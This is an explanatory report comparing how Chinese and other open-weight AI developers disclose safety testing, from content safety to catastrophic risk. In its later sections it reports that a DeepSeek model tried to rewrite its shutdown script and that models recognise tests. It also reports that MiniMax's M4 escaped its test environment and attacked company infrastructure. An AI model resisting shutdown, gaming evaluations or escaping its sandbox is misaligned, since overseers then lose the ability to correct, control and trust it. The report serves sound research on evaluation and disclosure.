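# Why Chinese AI Model Reports Cover Content Safety and Rarely Catastrophic Risk

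## What is a model safety report, and how does content safety differ from catastrophic risk?

In a model report, an AI developer describes how it built a particular model, how well the model performs and, sometimes, what harm it could do. Chinese companies release many of the world's strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify, and they usually publish some kind of report with each one. These reports tend to cover engineering in detail and safety only briefly, and the safety discussion is mostly about offensive or unlawful output. As of early December 2026, few of them discuss whether the model could help someone mount a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether it might act against the intentions of the people running it. The reasons for this are disputed.

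### The documents and their readers

Developers describe their models in technical reports, model cards and system cards. A technical report resembles a research paper and describes the model's architecture, training and scores on standard tests, mainly for other engineers who want to learn from the work or outperform it. A model card is much shorter, often a single page beside the download link, and lists the model's suitable uses, weaknesses and licence for people who want to run it. A system card covers both the model and whatever the developer has built around it, such as filters that screen requests and answers. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic report most of their safety testing in system cards, which sometimes run to more than a hundred pages. Safety researchers, journalists, corporate customers and officials read them.

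Developers use these labels loosely. When Tencent (2026), the company behind the messaging app WeChat, announced its Hy4 model on 4 November, it promised system cards within days. Tencent released the weights on 20 November, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) listed a "safety evaluation card" among the accompanying materials. Whether that is a system card under another name depends on what Tencent tested.

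Most of this publishing is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, but this is for regulators and businesses that build on the model. In China, a company must register a generative AI service with the regulator before offering it to the public, a step called filing (*beian*), and its submission goes to the regulator too. Some developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy setting out which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. A framework sets out commitments for future models and doesn't include results for any particular model.

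### What the tests ask

Content safety means preventing outputs that are unlawful, offensive, politically forbidden or otherwise harmful as text, image or sound. Testers usually ask a model a list of questions and judge each answer. In an early Chinese example from 2023, Hao Sun and four colleagues ranked 15 models this way (summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, 2026). Their test covered eight scenarios, including insults, discrimination, crime, privacy and mental health, and six ways of tricking a model into producing harmful output. A tester might ask for a joke that demeans an ethnic group, then ask again after telling the model to play a character who tells such jokes.

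Chinese safety lists also cover political topics. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Most Western testers would see nothing to test in that request, but a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to a Chinese safety standard classes such efforts as "undermining national unity". Two of the models, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, named no programmes and replied with statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures. The third, from Alibaba, named some but steered towards government-sponsored initiatives. The same reply can therefore count as safe on one list and as evasive or biased on another.

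Catastrophic misuse is when people use a model to cause mass harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. In a simple test, someone poses as an ordinary user and asks the model for help making a disease spread more easily, sometimes disguising the request, to see whether the model refuses.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could materially help someone cause catastrophic harm, or cause it by itself. The tester might place the model on an isolated network with a program that has a security flaw, switch off as many of the model's refusals as possible, and count how often it produces a working attack. The important comparison is with what people can already do using a search engine or an older model.

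Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its extreme outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. Testers typically give the model an ordinary task and watch what else it does. In late November 2026 the Beijing organisation Concordia AI reported such a test on a DeepSeek model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails, and in 12% with filters active. This difference is especially important for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model runs it without the provider's filters.

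Catastrophic risk comprises catastrophic misuse and severe misalignment. It overlaps somewhat with content safety. Sun and colleagues included crime and physical harm among their scenarios, so a question about explosives could appear in either kind of test. But a content test scores the model's output and counts a refusal as a pass. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much the model could help someone who got past the refusal, and with open weights a determined user can often train the refusal away. A model with any level of dangerous capability can therefore score very well on content safety.

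DeepSeek now draws much the same distinctions. On 3 December 2026 the company published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, a term it uses interchangeably with "frontier risk", as the newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation works through text, like the harms on a content list, but DeepSeek's concern is persuasion and deception that change how large numbers of people think or behave.

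DeepSeek's risk management policy includes three kinds of test: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether safeguards work (凤凰网, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026). DeepSeek separates the first two because being able to deceive is different from tending to deceive (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). The company also commits to testing any model intended for open release without the safeguards of its own online service (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Outside users will run the model without those safeguards.

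### One Chinese word for safety and security

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and appears in the terms for food safety and national security. The standard phrase for AI safety, 人工智能安全, can therefore refer to shielding users from bad output, protecting a model from hackers, protecting the state from subversion, or keeping an advanced system under human control. Translators have to choose one English word or use both. The China Media Project pointed out that a pledge signed by seventeen companies in December 2024 used this phrase in its Chinese title, while the English version used "AI safety and security".

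Official names also change in translation. China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, as it is called in English, as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association's Chinese name, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also gives, puts development first and means something closer to "research network on AI development and *anquan*".

Readers have interpreted the same phrase differently. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the 2024 pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville replied that ten of the seventeen signatories had also contributed to a content standard that puts the Party's political security first, and that the standard was the better guide to what they meant. A company can sign up to both meanings at once, so the two readings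 are not entirely opposed. Colville was writing in 2025, before Tencent and DeepSeek began to name cyber and biological risks in public.

Even those newer statements can be ambiguous. In its Chinese announcement of Hy4, reproduced in 高's *科技要闻｜科技周回顾（11.2～11.6）* (2026), Tencent says it will concentrate on risks such as 网络和生物安全. The single *anquan* (安全) in that phrase means both "cybersecurity" and either "biosafety" (preventing accidents) or "biosecurity" (preventing deliberate misuse). An "*anquan* evaluation" section in a Chinese model report could therefore cover a list of insults or a set of hacking tasks, and anyone comparing it with an English "safety" section has to look at the test items.

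### The nine developers

Nine companies come up often in the debate. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed their releases and found model-specific safety results for only 3.6%, as China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Four of the nine companies are large, established technology companies.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. In November 2026, it kept the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) describes this as a break with earlier flagships. Alibaba then released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Tencent's flagship, Hy4, has open weights under a licence that permits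 commercial use.

Baidu, best known for its search engine, makes the Ernie models. Its chief executive had long praised closed models, but the company released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (新华网, 2026) lists Baidu among the companies with a new model in November 2026 but does not name the model. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, runs the chatbot Doubao, which had 419 million users in September 2026, according to the count 高 cites. In 2025 ByteDance kept the main models behind Doubao closed and released smaller ones openly.

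The other five are start-ups. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. In September 2026 it launched V4.1-Flash, which Peng's *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026) calls the company's new flagship. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the permissive MIT licence.

Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Its K2 models of 2025 had open weights, and comparisons in November 2026 featured Kimi K3.1, as in the Korean developer post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai in English, makes the GLM series. It opened several GLM models in 2025 and launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026.

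MiniMax launched M4 on 4 December 2026 and promised to release the weights but gave no date, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek公开AI风险管理政策；MiniMax M4 上线，面向长时间编程和智能体任务* (2026). StepFun, a Shanghai company that makes the Step models, released Step-3 as an open model in 2025. Whether a developer is open depends on the model and the date, since Alibaba was both an open-weight developer and a closed one within three weeks.

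### Five explanations, and what a missing result can mean

There are five possible explanations for why Chinese model reports leave out catastrophic risk. The regulation account is that developers document what Chinese authorities check, and the authorities check content before a service may launch. The export-control account is that a published finding of dangerous capability could give US officials a reason to restrict the company, for instance by adding it to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American goods and technology to organisations on that list. The commercial account is that customers choose models on price and performance, so a chapter on catastrophic risk costs money and brings in no business. The belief account is that developers think the risks are small or distant, or think their own release has little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to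 the danger existing models already pose. The staffing account is that the companies have too few safety specialists to do the work.

These accounts explain different kinds of omission. A developer may never have run a test for catastrophic risk, or it may have run one and not published the result. A shortage of staff is a natural explanation for the first case, while fear of American sanctions fits the second better. A developer may also have published safety results that concern only content. A reader who merely counts safety sections will then credit it with work on catastrophic risk that the report does not contain.

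Companies that disclose nothing about safety may still have tested their models in private, as China Economic Review noted. Under DeepSeek's new policy, for example, the company may release open weights for a model at the global frontier in one of the four risk areas only if it has established a sufficient margin of safety, but it keeps the record of that margin internal, 刘 reported. If DeepSeek releases such a model and publishes no results, outsiders will not know whether it did the analysis.

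Precautions against misuse are also weak evidence that a company tested its model. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent said publicly it had filtered material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of Hy4's training data, and that Moonshot limited the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model in October. Both companies had evidently thought about misuse, but only testing the finished model would show whether the filtering worked. If a company publishes no test results, outsiders can test the model themselves, as Concordia AI did, but their results don't show what the developer knew.

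## How often do Chinese developers publish safety results, and on what?

SemiAnalysis published its count of safety disclosures in October 2026, in a report called *Beijing will not pace the frontier*. It checked 857 models that the nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for a published safety result for each specific model. According to China Economic Review, it found one for 31 models and no safety disclosure at all for 813. For ten of the other 13, the developer made claims about safety without giving figures, and for three, information about safety appeared only in press reports or accounts for investors.

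| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Safety claims without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| Mentions only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

The timing of safety results matters more for open weights than for a closed service. A company that finds a problem in a closed model after launch can change the filters or withdraw the model. It can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded, so a result that arrives months after launch comes too late to affect the decision to release.

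The matching rule excludes general assurances. A company that says on its website that it "red-teams" its models (has testers attack them to find weaknesses) gets no credit unless it gives a result for a named model. That is reasonable for judging whether a particular model is dangerous, but it makes the companies appear to say somewhat less about safety than they do.

### How much weight the count can bear

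Some releases are variants of the same model. DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, and also reported scores for a "base" version of each, the model before its final rounds of training. One launch can therefore add four entries to a list, and DeepSeek added a revised Pro in August. A company that tests only the largest of ten variants scores 10% by this method, even though it tested the one most likely to be dangerous.

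This inflates the denominator, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Suppose, to be generous to the companies, that the 857 releases came from only a fifth as many distinct models, or about 171, and that each of the 31 results belonged to a different model. Then 18% of models would have a result, and about 5% would have one by launch.

The count also pools releases from six calendar years. Few developers anywhere published tests for catastrophic risk in 2021, so the older releases pull the average down. A small model from 2022 counts as much as a flagship from 2026, although the flagship is far more likely to give someone a dangerous new ability. The average therefore can't show how the companies treat their strongest recent models, which can only be learned by reading the documents.

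This method misses private tests and results published after the researchers had finished, so the companies' testing may be better than the 3.6% suggests. But the 3.6% covers safety results of every kind, including scores for refusing to write insults. The share of releases with a published dangerous-capability evaluation can't be higher than that and is probably much lower.

### DeepSeek-R1: a detailed evaluation of content

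DeepSeek published a full safety evaluation of R1 with the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* printed on 17 September 2025, eight months after the model's launch. The longer text, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has a five-part safety appendix. DeepSeek's researchers first describe the risk control system that adds safeguards outside the model in the company's own online service. They then compare R1 with other leading models on six public safety benchmarks, test it on questions sorted by an in-house list of harms, repeat the exercise in several languages, and measure how well it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

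*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) rated the safety of the model by itself as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as "superior" with the risk control system added. The comparison was a little unfair to the bare model, because the scores for other companies' models included whatever external safeguards those companies used. But people who download R1 get the bare model, so the "moderate" rating applies to what they use.

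Nearly all of this is content safety and jailbreak resistance. A short ethics statement comes closest to addressing catastrophic misuse. It warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training by outsiders could weaken its built-in protections. None of the appendix's five parts measures how much R1 would help with such plans, as a dangerous-capability evaluation would, and none is devoted to misalignment.

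Outsiders had tested R1 months earlier, within weeks of its launch. Robust Intelligence, a division of the American network company Cisco, and the University of Pennsylvania together tried 50 harmful prompts on it, and R1 blocked none of them, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). This is compatible with DeepSeek's own rating of "moderate", which compared R1 with other models and didn't measure how many attacks get through.

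Some of the outside work had the same focus as DeepSeek's. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) used 3,100 test questions in 31 subcategories, written in Chinese and English and based on TC260-003, a Chinese standard for generative AI services. A second set wrapped such questions in common jailbreaks. The researchers had no model of their own to sell or protect in this case, and they still tested content, so the habit of equating safety with content doesn't come only from what developers want to hide.

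### DeepSeek V4: no safety results at launch

DeepSeek published less about safety with its next major generation. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has chapters on architecture, computing infrastructure, training and performance, but its table of contents lists no section on safety. The engineers write that they filtered machine-generated and templated text out of the web training data because it can make a model worse, and they don't mention removing hazardous material there. In the closing chapter, they discuss limitations such as the complexity of the design and gaps in their understanding of training stability. They plan to work on efficiency, speed, long tasks, images and better data.

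A lack of interest in testing doesn't explain the missing results. DeepSeek's engineers collected about 200 programming tasks from more than 50 colleagues, kept 30 after quality checks, and found that V4-Pro solved 67% of them at its highest effort setting. They also asked 85 of the company's developers and researchers whether the model was ready to be their main coding tool, and 52% said yes. Programming skill helps make a model useful for cyberattacks, so the company measured an ability closely related to a catastrophic risk but reported it only as a selling point.

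DeepSeek (2026) also published a short model card for V4, dated 27 April, which contains no safety results. It lists the model's design, size, licence, intended uses and data sources. The only risks it discusses are legal ones about data, chiefly privacy, and it describes in some detail how the company removes personal information. Its section on acceptable use requires people who use V4 through DeepSeek's servers to follow the company's terms of service. For people who download the weights, it refers only to the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what they use the model for.

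In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, an undated explainer separate from its model reports, DeepSeek writes that it assesses the safety of its models, carries out red teaming and trains them on special safety data. It says it also filters hate speech, pornography, violence and spam out of the training data. The company gives no figures and doesn't link these practices to a particular model, so under SemiAnalysis's matching rule they wouldn't count as a result for any release. Its list of misuse risks consists of privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, and omits weapons and large cyberattacks.

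V3.2, the model before V4, was an earlier case. DeepSeek documented no safety testing before it released the model's weights, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an opinion piece on the forum LessWrong. The writer also complained that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. That was true until DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026.

### Two late exceptions

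The revised V4 Pro was released on 13 August 2026, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model. Fifteen weeks later, Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but had no power to review, change or veto the findings. Because an outside organisation wrote and published it, the assessment isn't strictly a model report. It also appeared too late for SemiAnalysis to include.

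Concordia AI tested V4 Pro for risks in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open models in every area. The model could help a user find and exploit security flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat the human baseline on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia AI concluded that it might make certain laboratory problems easier for people who lack the knowledge to solve them.

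The safeguard test results were worse. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. External guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, but only when they were switched on. A model with modest dangerous capabilities can therefore be easier to misuse than a more capable one with good filters.

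The misalignment results need the most caution. Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of recognising a test, especially on two well-known benchmarks for misaligned behaviour, one of which tests resistance to shutdown. The rate at which the model rewrote shutdown scripts is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or might treat the situation as a game and resist more freely. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) had already reported in June that this awareness had risen in Chinese models from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

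The other exception is MiniMax's M4, released in December. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) relays the company's unusually frank account. During evaluation and training, M4 broke published encryption schemes that had no publicly reported breaks, and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences. MiniMax says it has restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

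These findings concern dangerous capability, and the escape from the test environment may also be evidence of misalignment. If M4 broke out to finish some other task, rather than because a tester asked it to, MiniMax also has a control problem. Ma's account doesn't make clear which happened, and it includes no success rates that another laboratory could try to reproduce.

The table sorts these documents by subject. "Results" means the document includes test findings, and "claims" means the developer only says it did the work.

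| Document | Content safety | Jailbreak resistance | Dangerous capability | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 paper, September 2025 (Guo and colleagues) | Results | Results | A warning, no measurement | None |
| V4 technical report, 2026 (*DeepSeek-V4*) | No section | No section | No section | No section |
| V4 model card, April 2026 (DeepSeek) | None | None | None | None |
| Explainer, undated (DeepSeek) | Claims | Claims of red teaming | None | None |
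| Commissioned test of V4 Pro, November 2026 (Concordia AI) | Not a test area | Results | Results | Results |
| MiniMax on M4, December 2026 (Ma) | None | None | Findings without rates | Unclear |

### Silence and the focus on content

Most Chinese releases come with no safety information. When developers do publish something, it has mostly been about content and jailbreaks, at least until the last weeks of 2026. The evidence that most releases lack safety information is much stronger, since it rests on a count of hundreds of releases by nine companies. The evidence for the focus on content comes from a handful of documents, most of them DeepSeek's, so it is weak evidence about the other eight companies.

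The reason companies test particular safety subjects need not explain whether they publish the results. If companies test content because Chinese regulators check it, that would explain the subjects in R1's safety appendix. It wouldn't explain why DeepSeek published no content scores with V4, since a company that has such scores can publish them.

Fear of American sanctions also doesn't easily explain why companies leave out content safety results. A company might well hide the discovery that its model can plan a cyberattack. But a high score for refusing to write racist jokes gives officials in Washington no reason to act, so the company could still publish plenty of content results. Doubt about catastrophic risk doesn't easily explain the omission either. Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are a fantasy may still accept that chatbots produce hate speech, and would have no reason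 to leave that out.

A shortage of safety staff could partly explain both how often Chinese developers publish safety results and what those results cover. Testing whether a model helps with laboratory work takes biologists and months of preparation, while running a public list of harmful questions takes an engineer and some computing time. The shortage would have to be severe to prevent a company from running even the second kind of test. It can't fully explain DeepSeek's case, because the company had already run content tests in several languages for R1.

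At first sight, the commercial explanation best fits the lack of published safety results. If customers don't ask for these results, a company gains little by publishing them. The same explanation might account for the focus on content if customers worry more about an embarrassing chatbot than a dangerous one, but showing that would take evidence of what customers ask for.

The contrast between R1 and V4 suggests that Chinese developers may publish safety results mainly when someone outside the company expects them, and that their silence may be partly due to nobody asking. R1's evaluation appeared with an article in a scientific journal, where editors and reviewers can ask for more. Nobody has that role when a company posts a report on its own. The Concordia AI test also involved an outside party, although DeepSeek took the first step. Two cases from one company are weak evidence, but the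 explanation could be checked against the other 29 or so releases for which SemiAnalysis found results.

### Outside scorecards

Several organisations grade AI developers or their models. Chinese companies tend to do badly, but the grades measure different things, and not all of them concern disclosure.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. No Chinese company reported such tests.

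The institute published another edition in December 2025. Chinese companies received the lowest overall grades, with Alibaba Cloud just behind DeepSeek, according to Newswav's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. On existential safety, which covers plans for preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all got an F. So did the American companies Meta and xAI, and no company got more than a D. Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that none of the companies had a robust strategy for controlling the superhuman systems they were racing to build. The F grades therefore separate the three leading companies from the rest more than they separate Chinese companies from American ones.

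According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the panel based these grades on evidence gathered up to 8 November 2025. That was before V4, the Concordia AI test and DeepSeek's policy. When the institute issued its findings in July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Such people are likely to grade harshly, but that should lower every company's marks and doesn't obviously explain why the Chinese companies came last. A more likely source of bias is that graders can only reward what they can find, which counts against companies that test in private.

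A newer scorecard avoids this problem by testing the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. A model does well if it refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. The index can show whether a developer's safeguards work even if the developer has published nothing. But like R1's safety appendix, it scores refusals and doesn't measure dangerous capability.

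The AI Agent Index reviewed published documents for 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web with little supervision, and also contacted their developers. Most of the agents came from the United States and China. Developers had published an agent-specific system card for only four of the 30, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. For agents, at least, missing documentation is normal in both countries, so a Chinese company that publishes nothing is not unusual.

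Chinese organisations have also made safety benchmarks. The newsletter ChinAI revisited three of them to see whether they were still maintained. Its author also found another from December 2024, which the Chinese benchmarking group SuperCLUE built with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It includes jailbreak prompts. The author warned against reading too much into an inactive leaderboard, because developers can run these benchmarks without telling the organisations that made them.

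## Do open-weight developers outside China report more?

Leaving catastrophic risk out of a model report may have little to do with China. Most of the nine companies give away weights while competing with richer American rivals, and a company in that position might omit the topic wherever it was based. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, is the best available comparison. It releases the weights of its flagship, trails the leading American laboratories and competes directly with DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. But it doesn't need a Chinese regulator's approval at home, and it has little reason to fear the Entity List. If Mistral reports as little about catastrophic risk as the Chinese start-ups do, neither Chinese rules nor American sanctions are needed to explain the omission.

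### Mistral's releases in 2025 and 2026

Mistral launched Medium 3 in May 2025 and kept its weights closed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares how much AI developers disclose, assessed Mistral on this model. Some companies wrote their own submissions, but the index team compiled Mistral's from public documents. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Medium 3 zero on all ten indicators for risks, mitigations and thresholds. Mistral hadn't listed the risks it considered, published any risk test, named an outside tester or said what level of risk would stop a release.

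The researchers found that Mistral had a moderation service that detects several kinds of harmful text, and that it had promised to test models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material. They gave no credit for either under risk evaluation because neither came with results for Medium 3. Mistral had, however, published at least 14 scores for coding, mathematics and other abilities, along with human comparisons against rival models.

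Mistral released its next flagship, Large 3, with open weights in December 2025. The model card that accompanies the download lists three known limitations: dedicated reasoning models can beat it at reasoning, vision-first models can beat it on images, and its size makes it hard to run. The card contains nothing on content safety, dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Its only restriction on use concerns other people's rights, such as intellectual property. Its coverage of risks is even thinner than that of DeepSeek's V4 card, which at least discusses privacy at some length.

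Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, is a partial exception. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October but held back the weights for about three weeks. It said that cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities would use that time to red-team a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber abilities, which is a sensible way to test a model meant for open release.

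When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it reported that the model refused on average 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public benchmarks. On the same test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94%, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma 4 84% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 51%. Mistral therefore published a model-specific safety result at launch, which SemiAnalysis found for only about 1% of Chinese releases. The result measures only refusals, though.

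Mistral also published figures on Large 4's cybersecurity capabilities. The preview version solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, which come from security competitions. It scored 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral said leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse to do it, and presented this as a reason to buy Large 4. Defenders need to reproduce a flaw to prove it is real, but attackers start the same way. Mistral therefore measured a potentially dangerous capability and advertised it, much as DeepSeek did with V4's programming skill.

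The French trade publication LeMagIT wrote in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) that opening the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and faults, although independent tests supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity. Mistral also released smaller models in this period, including Small 4, which it announced in March (Mistral, 2026). Three flagships are enough to show a pattern in the company's most important releases, but they don't cover everything it published.

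One outside test suggests that the missing results could have mattered. In May 2025 a security company tried to make two of Mistral's image-reading models, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, produce harmful material. Euronews (2025) reported that Pixtral Large was 60 times more vulnerable to producing child sexual exploitation content than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Mistral models were also 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. Ratios like these grow very large when the comparison models almost never fail, and security vendors profit from alarming findings. But Mistral had publicly committed to child safety, in a statement it still hosts as *Child abuse prevention*, and it had published no figures it could use to respond.

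### Mistral's missing framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, tracked which companies had done so in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The version from the second half of 2025 lists six companies that had agreed to publish a framework but had not done so, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and the Canadian start-up Cohere had all published one.

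Mistral doesn't appear to have published a framework since then, either to meet the Seoul promise or under the European Union's Code of Practice. Two of its Chinese competitors also appeared to have no published framework until at least late 2025. DeepSeek has now published more than Mistral about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Other open-weight releases

Larger American companies have said more about their open models. OpenAI released two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and their model card reports tests for forbidden content and jailbreaks. OpenAI also retrained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to imitate what a hostile user could do with the weights. It concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" threshold in its own safety framework. No Chinese developer had published a comparable test by then.

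Google's March 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 summarises content-safety testing and describes a set of questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Google judged the models' knowledge of these subjects to be low. The test is modest because knowing facts about a pathogen is different from being able to guide someone through laboratory work, but it addresses catastrophic misuse directly.

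In its April 2025 model card for Llama 4, Meta describes testing whether the models would help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation. Meta concluded that the models were unlikely to enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but gave no scores that outsiders could check.

Nvidia, which sells the chips most models run on, also makes open models called Nemotron. It tested Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, for unsafe content and ran an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses such as jailbreaks. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Its report on OLMo 2, published around the start of 2025, includes scores on standard refusal and jailbreak benchmarks. Neither developer reported a dangerous-capability evaluation with these releases.

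The table covers the same four subjects as the earlier table for Chinese documents. Where an entry is "None found", the developer may still have published a result elsewhere.

| Release | Content safety | Jailbreak resistance | Dangerous capability | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 (closed) | General commitments, no results | None | None | None |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | None | None | None | None |
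| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | None found | Refusal rates for cyber requests | Cyber scores, used in marketing | None found |
| OpenAI gpt-oss, August 2025 | Results | Results | Results, including after hostile retraining | None found |
| Google Gemma 3, March 2025 | Summary of results | None found | Test of hazardous knowledge | None found |
| Meta Llama 4, April 2025 | Claims | Claims of red teaming | Findings without scores | None found |
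| Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 | Results | Results | None found | None found |
| Ai2 OLMo 2, 2024–25 | Results | Results | None found | None found |

The misalignment column is almost empty, so Chinese developers were hardly unusual in leaving that subject out of reports on open models. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all addressed dangerous capabilities for open releases in 2025. DeepSeek left them out of its V4 report in 2026, when models were far more capable and there was more to test.

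Open-weight developers outside China also focus on content safety. Nvidia and Ai2 reported much the same mix of content and jailbreak tests as DeepSeek did for R1, although they had no Chinese content standard to meet. Public benchmarks for harmful questions are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare, which may be enough to explain why developers use them.

### What European and Californian law require

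The companies in the table work under different laws, which could explain some of the differences between them. The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models mainly by the computing power used to train them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations have transparency and copyright duties. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. Providers of freely licensed open models below the upper threshold are exempt from much of the documentation duty.

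The Act is vague about how to do this, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary guide. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), has a chapter on safety and security for providers of the most advanced models. A company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the law, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Companies can also prove compliance in other ways.

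*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four systemic risks that the code's signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's new policy covers nearly the same risks. The four don't include insults or political speech, so a provider can't meet these duties with content tests alone.

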